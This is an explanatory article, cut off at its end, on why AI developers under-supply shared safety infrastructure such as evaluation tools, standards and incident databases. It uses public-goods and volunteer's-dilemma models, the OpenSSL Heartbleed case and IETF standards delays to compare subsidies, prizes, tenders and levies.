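# Subsidies and penalties for shared AI safety infrastructure

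## Why AI developers under-supply shared safety infrastructure

Shared safety infrastructure consists of the tools, standards, data, institutions and research that make artificial intelligence (AI) safer across the industry, whoever paid for them. All developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, use it. A developer that pays for a better safety test also improves its competitors' testing, so economic theory predicts that the industry will build too little shared infrastructure. Governments and industry bodies can respond by subsidizing firms that contribute or penalizing firms that do not.

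The main kinds of infrastructure, with an example of each, are:

- Evaluation tools: Inspect, free software from the UK's AI Security Institute for running safety tests on language models.
- Technical standards: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses.
- Incident and threat reporting: the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.
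- Independent evaluators: METR, a non-profit organisation in California that measures what advanced models can do without human help.
- Published safety research: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper in which researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities listed open problems in preventing accidents.

### Public goods, club goods and free riders

A public good is one that people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop non-payers from using. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* is national defence, which protects every resident, whether or not they pay tax. A club good can also be used without leaving less for others, but its supplier can exclude non-payers, as a cinema does. A free rider is a firm that benefits from a shared good without paying its share.

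Inspect, the incident database and the 2016 paper are public goods in this sense, since anyone can download them and one person's use leaves no less for others. ISO, the international standards body, sells copies of ISO/IEC 42001, so the text of that standard is a club good, although the price is low. Threat reports can be either public goods or club goods, because a firm that discovers a new method of attack may publish it or tell only the members of a closed group. The owner of test questions often has to keep them secret, because a developer that trains its model on the questions makes the resulting scores worthless. That secrecy also lets the owner exclude whomever it likes.

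METR fits the definition of a public good worst. When its staff spend a week testing one developer's model, they cannot spend that week on another's. Its testing is therefore closer to an ordinary private service, even though the methods and findings it publishes are open to all. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between the knowledge that safety research produces, which often behaves like a public good, and the computing power, funding and specialists that the research uses, which do not.

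Technology and law can turn a public good into a club good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude listeners. Property law can exclude people just as effectively. Whoever builds a safety tool therefore partly decides whether it is a public or a club good. Restricting access gives other developers a reason to pay, but it saves little, because one more user costs almost nothing to serve, and it leaves the excluded developers' models less well tested.

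### A game with five developers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, free riding threatens a shared good when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, each would lose more by contributing than it would gain, and each member's choice has little effect on the others' choices. The problem may leave some members contributing while others free ride, or it may mean that nobody contributes and the good is never produced.

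A small game makes the arithmetic visible. Five developers hold $10m each. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, how much to put into a common fund for safety infrastructure, and every dollar in the fund returns $0.40 of benefit to each of the five, contributor or not. If *cᵢ* is what developer *i* contributes and *C* is the total from all five, both in millions of dollars, developer *i* finishes with

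10 − *cᵢ* + 0.4 × *C*.

When all five contribute everything, the fund holds $50m and each developer finishes with 0.4 × 50 = $20m. When nobody contributes, each keeps its $10m. If four contribute and one does not, the fund holds $40m. The four finish with $16m, and the free rider has the same $16m of benefit plus the $10m it kept, which makes $26m. A single developer's position, for each number of others that contribute in full, is:

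| Others contributing | If it contributes | If it keeps its money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4m | $10m |
| 1 | $8m | $14m |
| 2 | $12m | $18m |
| 3 | $16m | $22m |
| 4 | $20m | $26m |

In every row, a developer ends with $6m more if it keeps its $10m than if it contributes it. Each dollar it contributes returns only $0.40 to it, a loss of 60 cents whatever the others do. The same dollar produces 5 × $0.40 = $2.00 for the group. Each developer therefore keeps its $10m, and all five end with half of what they would have had if everyone had contributed.

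The dilemma arises only when each dollar contributed returns between $0.20 and $1.00 to each of the five developers. Below $0.20, the five together would get back less than they paid, so the infrastructure would not be worth building. Above $1.00, each developer would contribute out of self-interest.

It also depends on the assumption that firms don't react to each other, which is doubtful in an industry with few leading firms. Suppose three of the five sign a pact to contribute. Each signatory ends up with $12m, more than the $10m it would have if nobody contributed, while the two outsiders get $22m each. A signatory that leaves gets $18m if the other two keep contributing, but only $10m if its departure ends the pact. David Hume described this difference in the eighteenth century, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow,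 because each sees that the project fails without him, but a thousand cannot. The leading AI developers are closer in number to Hume's two neighbours than to his thousand, which gives some reason to hope for voluntary agreement, though each firm would still prefer to stay out and collect $22m while others contribute.

### How much infrastructure is enough

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson set out the condition for an efficient amount of a public good. For an ordinary good, each buyer should go on buying until one more unit is worth to that buyer just what it costs. Everyone uses the same unit of a public good at once, so the values have to be added up: supply should grow until the sum of what all users would give for one more unit equals the cost of that unit. In symbols, with *MBᵢ* for the marginal benefit to user *i* (the value of one more unit) and *MC* for the marginal cost,

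*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MBₙ* = *MC*.

Textbooks often write the same condition as Σ *MRSᵢ* = *MRT*. The left side adds up how much of a private good each user would give up for one more unit of the public good, and the right side is how much of the private good society must give up to produce that unit.

In the five-developer game, every dollar contributed costs $1.00 and brings the five developers $2.00 in total, so the efficient choice is to contribute everything. Real infrastructure has diminishing returns, so Samuelson's condition gives a specific efficient amount. Suppose that the first dollar spent on a common test suite is worth $1.20 to each of the five developers, and that this value falls by 2 cents with every million dollars already spent. A developer that considers only its own benefit stops at $10m, where the next dollar is worth $1.00 to it. The others then have no reason to add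 more, whoever paid the $10m. Samuelson's condition holds at $50m, where the next dollar is worth $0.20 to each developer and so $1.00 to all five. The industry therefore builds a fifth of the efficient amount, which is a better picture of under-supply in AI than the bare game, in which nobody builds anything.

Some projects can't be built in part, and these are worth building if their combined value to users exceeds the total cost. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a radio station costs 150 and two people each value it at 100. Neither will buy it alone, because the buyer would lose 50, even though they value it at 200 together and would each gain 25 by splitting the cost.

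The condition is hard to apply because a government cannot observe how much each firm values the infrastructure. If it knew, it could charge each firm accordingly. If it asks firms instead, any firm that expects to be charged more for reporting a higher value has a reason to under-report.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

So far every dollar has counted the same, whoever gave it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. If *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the efforts of five developers and *X* is the amount of safety that all of them enjoy, the main cases are:

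- Sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₅. Every contribution adds something.
- Weakest link: *X* = the smallest of the efforts. The least careful member sets the level for everyone.
- Best shot: *X* = the largest of the efforts. One success is enough for all.

Blomquist and colleagues find examples of each in AI. Joint development of standards for safety assessment behaves like a sum because it needs cumulative work from many parties. Incident reports do too, since each report adds a case to the record. Basic safety capability and monitoring, wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, is a weakest-link good. Disease surveillance is similar, because an outbreak in one unmonitored country can spread to the others. Their best-shot example is a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Once one laboratory has made the breakthrough,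 the others can adopt it.

The temptation to free ride differs sharply between these cases. Suppose four developers each make an effort of 10 and the fifth makes an effort of 2. Under the sum rule, the total is 42, and the fifth has saved 8 units of effort while losing little safety. Under the weakest-link rule, the level is 2 for everybody, so the fifth has reduced its own protection as well as the others'. Under the best-shot rule, the level is 10, and it would still be 10 if three of the other four had made no effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reasoned that free riding should be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. In their experiments, where subjects moved one after another, behaviour followed that pattern closely.

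A shared good can still be supplied when most firms free ride. If the good is "best-shot", meaning it depends on a single best effort, the most efficient outcome may be for one firm to supply it and the rest to free ride. The danger is that every firm waits for another to supply it, which is known as the volunteer's dilemma. The economist Scott Barrett classified global public goods by what it takes to supply them, in a table that AI Impacts (2016) reprinted and applied to AI. In his classification, best-shot goods may need an agreement on who pays, but enforcement is not normally hard. Goods that depend on total effort need both cost sharing and enforcement. Weakest-link goods need universal minimum standards and funding for some of the parties that lag behind, and enforcement is difficult unless the parties only have to coordinate. Barrett also included "mutual restraint", such as the non-use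 of nuclear weapons, which needs no financing but depends entirely on enforcement.

Barrett was writing about countries, and a country may value defence against asteroids enough to pay for all of it. A developer whose investors expect a return is less likely to feel that way about a proof technique that its rivals will copy. His categories still help in choosing a remedy. For a best-shot good, it makes sense to pay one capable supplier, and fining the other four for not duplicating the work would be wasteful. For a good that depends on the sum of contributions, a payment or charge on every contributed dollar fits. For a good that depends on the weakest link, giving the leaders more money does nothing, and the remedy has to reach the weakest firm, either by helping it improve or by charging it for lagging. AI Impacts placed the technical problem of controlling very advanced AI in the single-best-effort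 class, but only "in isolation", since a race between developers could lead the winner to skip the solution.

### Paying for safety and practising it

A firm can fail to help build a safety method or fail to use one. A contribution duty requires a firm to help pay for or build shared safety infrastructure. A compliance duty requires it to meet a safety rule in its own products and operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel distinction among free rider problems. In some, members must give up resources to create a good, as when volunteers defend a country. In others, they must hold back from doing harm, as when factories limit pollution.

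The duty to contribute to shared safety infrastructure is separate from the duty to comply with safety rules, and a developer can meet either one while breaking the other. It might give $10m to a common research fund and then release a model it has barely tested, or it might test every model carefully using free tools to which it has never contributed. Checking a contribution mostly means reading accounts, whereas checking compliance means learning what happened inside a company during development. A law that requires developers to test their models does not by itself pay for anyone's test suite, although it may make developers want a good one more.

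*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is an early account, mainly about compliance, of why developers might neglect safety. All three authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation. It starts from the usual reasons firms make safe products: customers pay more for them, courts award damages for unsafe ones, and regulators impose rules. These incentives are weaker in AI because customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model and regulators are not much better placed to do so. Many harms also fall on people who never bought the product, and a company can move to escape a national rule.

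Competition makes the problem worse. Testing takes time, so if the first firm to market gains the most, a developer can get ahead by testing less, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Once all have cut their testing, they are in roughly the same order as before, but their systems are more dangerous. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. Their argument requires at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and they concede that latecomers sometimes do better, partly because they can free ride on the leader's research. Drug companies also gain by being early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of failures.

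Their model is a game between two developers. Let *a* be a developer's payoff when both develop responsibly, *b* its payoff when it alone does, *c* when only the other does, and *d* when neither does. If *p* is the chance it gives to the other's cooperating, it should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive as trust (*p*) rises, as *a* and *b* rise, and as *c* and *d* fall. In an invented example with *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 12 and *d* = 4, defecting has the higher expected payoff at every value of *p*, so trust alone does not lead to cooperation. A fine of 3 for defecting lowers *c* to 9 and *d* to 1, which makes cooperating the better choice when *p* is above one half. A fine of 4 makes it the better choice at any *p* above zero. So a penalty can be too small to change developers' choices, or large enough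 to work only where they already trust one another to some degree.

One solution Askell and colleagues propose is for developers to pool resources on widely useful safety work, for instance by sharing datasets for safety research, agreeing on common benchmarks and working jointly on verification. Joint work produces methods that each firm can use. It also shows each firm what the others are investing in, which builds the trust needed for compliance.

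### How far the public-good argument reaches

The case for treating AI safety as a public good is that a developer pays the whole cost of a safety advance while much of the benefit goes to others. Blomquist and colleagues argue that methods for making models more robust or easier to interpret spread through the field even when a company restricts them for a time, because researchers have long published openly. They also argue that preventing an accident in one country spares people in others. A firm that cannot charge for these benefits will ignore them when deciding how much safety work to do. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much safety work goes undone or recommend a particular policy.

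They also record several objections to their own framing. Calling safety everyone's responsibility can weaken the claim that the few companies building the most powerful systems should answer for them. A company that expects to have to share its discoveries may do less research. Safety work is also often hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. Better interpretability, for example, helps a developer supervise a model and may also help it build a stronger one. They think testing protocols, incident-response procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be separated from capabilities work, but that improvements in reliability and methods for supervising systems on tasks people find hard to check mostly cannot.

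This entanglement affects the size of the shortfall. In the five-developer game, suppose that a dollar spent on some kind of safety work returns $0.40 to each developer as before, and also brings the firm that spends it *v* dollars of extra profit because customers prefer a model that makes fewer mistakes. The firm will then spend the dollar without a subsidy if 0.40 + *v* is greater than 1, which means *v* must exceed $0.60. Reliability work may well bring in that much extra profit. A public incident database probably does not, since customers are unlikely to choose a chatbot because its maker reports failures thoroughly. A subsidy for all "safety work" would therefore pay developers for a lot of work they would have done anyway.

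Developers will fund safety work without a subsidy when it helps sell their products, but its commercial value also gives them a reason to keep the results from competitors. Blomquist and colleagues expect rival states to withhold results for similar reasons. A grant for this research would change little, because the developer would do it anyway. The payment would have to be for publishing the results, and it would have to exceed what the developer gains by keeping them secret.

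## Paying one firm to build what all will use

Some shared infrastructure needs only one supplier. Once one developer has written a good test suite for a particular danger, or a usable first draft of a technical standard, a second version adds little. Such projects resemble Hirshleifer's best-shot goods, and each firm would rather let another do the work.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, turned this problem into a game. Each of *n* firms decides whether to build the good, without knowing what the others will do. If at least one firm builds it, all *n* receive a benefit *b*, and if none does, they all receive nothing. Each firm that builds, called a volunteer, pays a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*.

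Suppose a test suite would cost $40m to build and be worth $100m to each of five developers. Each developer's best choice depends on what the others do, unlike in the contribution game with a common fund, where keeping its money was always best. If a developer expects a rival to build the suite, it should not build one itself, since it will get the $100m benefit without spending anything. If it is sure nobody else will act, it should build the suite even without a subsidy, because it gains $60m instead of nothing.

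An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no firm can gain by changing only its own. If no firm chooses at random, this game has five equilibria, and in each a different firm builds alone. Koh, Kumar and Goh (2024), in *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma*, prove this for a version in which volunteers split the cost, and the same reasoning works when each pays in full. If nobody builds, any firm gains by building, and if two build, either gains by stopping. If exactly one builds, it would lose its benefit by stopping, and any other firm would only add to its costs by building too.

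The five developers gain a combined $460m when only one of them builds the suite, the highest total possible in the game. Each wants the suite enough to build it alone if no other developer will, but they have no agreement on who should build it, and each prefers the four equilibria in which another developer does.

If the firms are alike and cannot talk, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which they all behave the same way. Each abstains with some probability *q* and builds otherwise. A firm will leave its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it. Building is worth *b* − *c* for certain. Abstaining is worth *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 firms abstain too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n* − 1). So

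*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)),

which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). Nobody builds when all *n* firms abstain, and the probability of that is

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

For the five developers, *q* is 0.4^(1/4), or about 0.80, and the suite goes unbuilt with probability 0.32. Adding firms makes failure more likely, because each relies more on the others:

| Number of firms | Chance that each one builds | Chance that nobody builds |
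|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 3 | 37% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |

People in experiments follow only half of this pattern. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, varied group size and found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups. But contrary to the pattern, larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteers at all. Goeree and colleagues could explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who volunteers by chance. A company board that debates a $40m project for months is less likely to volunteer by chance, so the result is only mildly reassuring about AI developers.

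Each developer also averages only $60m, which it could have guaranteed itself by always building, so hoping to free ride gains it nothing. Diekmann pointed out this weakness in the original game.

### What a subsidy buys

If a government pays $20m to every developer that builds the suite, a volunteer's net cost falls to $20m. *q* then falls to 0.2^(1/4), or 0.67, and the chance that nobody builds falls from 0.32 to 0.13. The expected number of volunteers is 1.66, so the government expects to spend 1.66 × $20m, or about $33m. A $20m fine on every developer that abstained would have the same effect on their choices.

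Some of the subsidy pays for work that another firm is also doing. The subsidy raises the chance that two or more developers build the suite from 27% to 54%. Because it only moves money from the government to the firms, the total gain is the developers' benefits minus what they spend on building. That gain averages $300m without the subsidy and $367m with it, compared with $460m when exactly one firm builds.

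A bigger payment helps only up to a point. The best flat payment in this example is $32m, which raises the average gain to $385m and costs the government about $75m. As the payment approaches the full $40m, all five developers build the suite, the government's bill approaches $200m, and the average gain falls back to $300m. Covering everyone's costs in full is thus no better than offering no subsidy, because a flat subsidy pays the fifth builder as much as the first.

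Small payments can matter more when the good needs several volunteers. Suppose a test suite is useful only if one developer writes it and another checks it independently. A developer that expects no partner won't start, because a lone volunteer would lose its $40m. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2013) models a fixed pot of money that volunteers divide among themselves. In the model, once the pot exceeds the cost of a single volunteer, a situation in which nobody volunteers is no longer stable, because the first firm to come forward could keep the whole pot. A pot only slightly larger than that cost may still leave the group stuck with few volunteers. The model's players are a large population that gradually adopts whatever pays best, unlike five companies that can negotiate contracts, but a lone volunteer compares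 the same cost and reward in both cases.

### Tenders, prizes and shared costs

If firms fail to agree on who should build the test suite, the direct remedy is for an industry body to publicly name one developer. The others then expect that developer to build the suite and have no reason to duplicate it, and the named firm still does better by building it than by leaving it unbuilt. Naming a firm could in principle cost the public nothing. The named firm will complain that it is paying for its rivals' test suite, but refunding its whole $40m costs only $7m more than the expected bill for the flat $20m subsidy. Naming one firm and refunding it also removes the 13% risk of failure and the duplicated work.

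Developers could decide among themselves who builds what. Diekmann found that the game has a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can talk freely. Five developers that need five test suites could each build one. Each would spend $40m and receive $500m of benefit, a net gain of $460m, compared with $300m if they left all five projects to chance.

A tender chooses the supplier by price. Suppose the five developers could build the suite for $40m, $50m, $60m, $70m and $80m respectively, and the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. Each developer gets the suite no matter who builds it, so none has a reason to bid above or below its own cost. The cheapest developer wins, spends $40m and receives $50m. The government pays $17m more than the flat subsidy's expected cost, but it gets one suite for certain. Universities and independent evaluators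 can also bid, which matters if the developers don't want a rival to write their tests.

A prize pays for a finished result. Suppose the government offers $40m to one developer chosen at random from those that build a working suite. The chance of failure is then 13%, the expected number of volunteers is 1.69, and the expected outlay is $35m. These results are almost the same as with $20m for every volunteer, so a prize does nothing to prevent duplication. It is most useful when the government cannot tell in advance who will succeed and several attempts are worth having. If each attempt at a new verification method has an even chance of working, a second independent attempt raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, whereas a second copy of a routine test suite brings no such gain.

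Volunteers could also split the cost afterwards. In the version Koh and colleagues use, which they credit to Weesie and Franzen, one volunteer pays everything, two pay half each, and so on. If the five developers follow this rule and build the suite jointly, it costs $40m in total however many volunteer, and the chance that nobody volunteers drops to 15% without any public money.

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody builds | Expected public outlay | Average total gain |
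|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 32% | $0 | $300m |
| $20m to every volunteer | 13% | $33m | $367m |
| One $40m prize | 13% | $35m | $369m |
| Volunteers share the cost | 15% | $0 | $393m |
| One named supplier, fully paid | 0% | $40m | $460m |

Choosing one builder by lot from the firms that offer gives each firm the same expected cost as sharing does, so the risk is also 15%. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that the risk still rises with group size under such a rule. In this example, it rises from 6% with two firms to 17% with ten.

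The risk that no firm builds disappears if all users must share the builder's costs, including those that never volunteered. Each of the five firms would pay $8m and come out $92m ahead, and none could gain by waiting for another to build. But someone has to compel unwilling firms to pay, which makes this effectively a levy. A builder that can pass on all its costs also has little reason to keep them low.

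### Waiting for someone else to act

Developers seldom make this choice just once and all at the same time. Each can see that the suite doesn't exist yet and can wait to see if a rival builds it. Economists call such a contest a war of attrition. Biologists first used the model to study conflict, according to Levin's *Wars of Attrition* (2004).

Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, modelled the supply of a public good as a waiting game. Everyone values the good equally, but each knows only its own cost of supplying it. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, summarise the result that those with higher costs wait longer, so the cheapest supplier eventually acts. Waiting also prevents duplication, since only one player ends up making the effort, as Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg note of contests over best-shot goods. But everyone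 goes without the good until that player acts.

Waiting for a rival to build can cost developers as much as deciding blindly. Suppose five identical developers would each gain $100m from a shared safety suite that costs $40m to build, and each discounts future gains at 10% a year. A developer that builds now gains $60m after costs, so it loses $6m for each year it waits. Waiting is worth that loss only if there is a 15% chance each year that one of its four rivals will build the suite and save it the $40m. Each developer therefore acts at a rate of 3.75% a year and the five together at 18.75%, so the suite arrives after 5.3 years on average. At the start, its expected value to each developer, after costs, is $60m, the same as in the one-shot game. A $20m subsidy for the builder cuts the average wait to two years, and the government pays it only once.

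Many AI test suites would be worthless if developers waited five years to build them, but a known expiry date can prompt a firm to build sooner. Bilodeau and Slivinski showed that if everyone knows everyone else's costs and benefits, and the good is useful only for a limited time, one firm builds it immediately. Suppose a suite costs $40m, will be useful for the next five years, and is worth $30m a year to one developer and $25m a year to another, both discounting at 10%. Building stops being worth the cost for the second developer after 3.3 years and for the first after 3.6. Both know that between those dates only the first would build. The second will therefore not build shortly before the 3.3-year mark, because it can wait a little longer for the first to do so. Applying the same reasoning to each earlier date, the first developer sees that it gains nothing by waiting and builds the suite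 at once.

More generally, if firms are otherwise alike, the volunteer is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the one that is most impatient, or the one that will use the good for longest. This result depends on firms having this information about each other, which AI developers guard. An industry body could still shorten the wait for a volunteer by publishing an estimate of which firm stands to gain most and asking that firm first.

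### OpenSSL and the Heartbleed flaw

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. By 2014 much of the internet depended on it, including large technology companies that could easily have paid for its upkeep. In April of that year Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for the project, wrote that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Most of the foundation's income came from consulting and support contracts, and only one person worked on the code full time.

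That month, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years. The code did not check the length of certain messages, so an outsider could read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, about $3.9m in all. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and supported other neglected projects.

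Any one of the thirteen companies could have paid the whole sum and still gained more than it spent, so this looks much like a volunteer's dilemma. No company acted until a disaster made the need obvious and a neutral organisation asked them all at once. The case is weaker evidence about what money can achieve, because reviewers can miss bugs in well-funded projects too, and nobody knows whether a second full-time developer would have caught this one.

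Later arrangements don't rely on an emergency to raise money. The Open Source Security Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, took over from the initiative in 2020 and collects regular dues from its members. Google and Microsoft put $5m into its Alpha-Omega project in 2022 to find and fix flaws in widely used software. In the same year, Germany set up what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency, which uses public money to hire maintainers and security specialists for specific work. This is close to naming one supplier and paying it. Payment for a comparable AI test suite would have to continue after release, because tests also need repair as models change.

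### Who pays to write a standard

Someone also has to write the first draft of a technical standard, and most standards bodies leave participants to pay for that work. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites an estimate that a medium-sized or large company using technology spends $50,000 a year on each body it joins. Firms that contribute technology may spend considerably more. Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 such bodies in 2003. At $50,000 per body, each company would have spent more than $7.5m a year.

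A firm that only wants a sensible standard can let others write it, while one that already sells a product or owns patents has more to gain by taking part. Farrell and Simcoe therefore expect firms with a stake in a particular solution to be over-represented among those writing the standard.

A stake in what the text says changes the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a developer gains an extra $50m from writing the text its own way, because its products already comply. That exceeds the $40m cost, so the developer will write a draft even if a rival is also writing one. If several developers are in this position, too many will volunteer, and the delay will come later, when each holds out for its own draft. Bilodeau and Slivinski noted a similar reversal in university departments, where someone may run for chair only to keep a colleague from getting the job.

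In 1988 Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled a standards committee as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. According to Farrell and Simcoe, they concluded that a committee is more likely than the open market to settle on one standard but takes longer on average. If the competing proposals are equally good, tossing a coin at the start is better than waiting. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Klemperer and Bulow (1999) added that a firm that gives up on its own proposal still suffers until the committee chooses a standard. In their model, when each firm gives in does not depend on how many others must also give in or on what they do.

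Farrell and Simcoe asked whether the delay buys better standards. In their model, two firms each have a proposal, and each knows only the quality of its own. If the committee adopts a proposal of quality *q*, its sponsor gets *W* × *q* and the other firm gets *L* × *q*, with *W* larger than *L*. They measure vested interest as

*v* = (*W* − *L*) / *L*.

A firm with a better proposal holds out longer, so the better proposal wins. The wait is proportional to *v*. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the losing proposal has quality 0.5, and firms discount at 10% a year. With *W* = 3 and *L* = 1, *v* is 2 and the loser gives in after nearly six years. If a rule on cheap patent licences shifts the shares to *W* = 2.4 and *L* = 1.6, *v* falls to 0.5 and the better proposal still wins, but after about 17 months.

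Rivals might agree sooner if they paid each other, but standards bodies discourage that. Farrell and Simcoe mention that such payments risk antitrust trouble, since customers seldom take part in the negotiations. Firms might also submit weak proposals just to be paid to withdraw them.

### Delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The best measurements of such delay come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), the economist Timothy Simcoe used the IETF's public archives to test whether commercial stakes slow a committee down. When the IETF began in 1986, most of its participants were academic and government researchers. Between 1993 and 2001, the share from private companies rose from about half to more than 80%.

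Anyone may submit a draft to an IETF working group. The group's chair decides whether there is "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants. A steering group of about twenty people then invites comments from the whole organisation and decides whether to publish. Some drafts become official standards, while others are published as informational or experimental documents, which go through the same process but carry no endorsement.

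Simcoe used the unendorsed documents as a comparison group. A slow chair or a difficult technology can delay them just as it can delay standards, but companies have little reason to fight over them. For each working group, he calculated the share of organisations on its mailing list with commercial internet addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then tested whether, as this share rose, the wait for standards grew more than the wait for unendorsed documents. If commercial groups were only tackling harder problems, both kinds of document should have slowed down.

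The sample covered 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups, submitted between 1993 and 2003. Standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision, compared with 595 for unendorsed documents. In the main estimate, from 1,166 published documents, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to an unendorsed document. Commercial participation in the working groups rose by about 30 points over the period, so Simcoe attributes almost eight months of extra deliberation per standard to commercialisation.

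The figure varies with the method. Comparing documents within the same working group gives 5.4 days per point. Correcting for the chance that authors moved contested drafts off the standards track gives 12.3, though with a wide margin of error. Part of the 7.8 days comes from the unendorsed documents, which were published faster in more commercial groups. For standards alone, the estimate is 4.2 days per point, or about four months for the whole 30-point rise. All these estimates point in the same direction, and most imply roughly four to eight months for the whole rise.

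Commercial participation slowed standards more in the upper layers of the network, close to users' applications, than in the older, lower layers. New products were appearing quickly in the upper layers, and companies had more at stake there. One working group on instant messaging received rival proposals from Microsoft and AOL while the two were competing for that market. AI evaluation probably resembles the upper layers, because developers are already selling the systems that a standard would be used to judge.

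Simcoe does not claim the extra time was wasted. Standards that took longer also received more citations, which may mean they were better or only that they mattered more. The internet also grew enormously in these years. His results still suggest that a standards body cannot easily combine speed, open membership, consensus and companies' freedom to keep ownership of the technology they propose.

### When the drafter writes the rules to suit itself

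If a government pays a developer to draft a safety standard, the developer may write tests that its own models pass easily and its rivals' models fail. Suppose a neutral draft costs $40m to write and is worth $100m to each of five developers, for a net total of $460m. A slanted draft costs the same but is worth $150m to the drafter and $70m to each of the other four, for a net total of $390m. The drafter nets $110m from the slanted draft and only $60m from the neutral one, so it would write the slanted one without a subsidy, and a $20m grant would make it richer without changing the text.

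The objection is therefore strong against paying whoever volunteers, especially since the firms with the most to gain from a slant are the most likely to volunteer. It is much weaker against subsidies for everyone else. If the cost of taking part keeps disinterested firms away, as Farrell and Simcoe argue, then paying for universities, small companies and independent evaluators to attend should reduce the influence of those with a stake. In the example, it would be worth spending up to $70m more on a neutral drafter than on the slanted one.

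Wider participation can also slow agreement. At the IETF, standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer than others, again relative to unendorsed documents. Simcoe attributes this to such authors having less to trade. A company can offer a patent licence or give way on one standard in return for support on another, while a professor who cares about a single document cannot. The estimate shrinks to three months and loses statistical significance when he compares documents within the same group, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

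Several safeguards keep the drafter from controlling the final text. The IETF separates writing from approval, so the author proposes a text, the working group debates it, and the steering group can send it back. Farrell and Simcoe propose letting a neutral participant break a deadlock, even if that participant knows nothing about the quality of the proposals. A short contest lets a clearly weak proposal drop out, and a random choice then prevents an endless argument between two good ones. A government agency could break the deadlock by promising to adopt whatever the industry agrees on before a deadline, and to make its own choice if there is no agreement by then. A large customer could also break it by adopting one version.

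If every participant must license its patents cheaply, a developer gains less from having its own method adopted, so it has less reason to hold out for it. Farrell and Simcoe find that reducing this vested interest can strengthen the incentive to improve proposals, even though winning is worth less, because a firm with less to gain from stubbornness does better by bringing a good proposal. Patent rules do not cover every advantage, however. A developer that has already trained its models on one kind of test benefits when that test becomes the standard, even if it owns no patents.

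A dominant firm can also take its draft to another standards body. In Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's 2006 model, companies choose the friendliest body whose approval will still convince customers. A firm with a self-serving draft may therefore avoid a committee with strict rules, unless customers or regulators recognise only that committee.

For early work, a funder could borrow a less burdensome precaution from the IETF. The IETF published one proposal for managing network congestion as an experimental document, without endorsing it, and the ideas returned later as a candidate standard after people had tried them out. A funder of AI evaluations could likewise pay one team to write a first version, publish it with the code and data, and leave endorsement to a separate decision. Companies have less reason to fight over a text that does not yet bind anyone, and rivals can look for a slant before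 the text becomes part of the standard.

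## Matching grants and compulsory levies

Paying one named supplier suits a test suite, which someone only has to write once. Safety research has no such end point, and each extra dollar buys a little more of it regardless of which developer spends it, so the aim is to raise the total spent on research. Under some conditions, taxing developers to fund research does not raise the total, because they cut their own research spending by exactly the amount of the tax.

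### How a tax can leave the total unchanged

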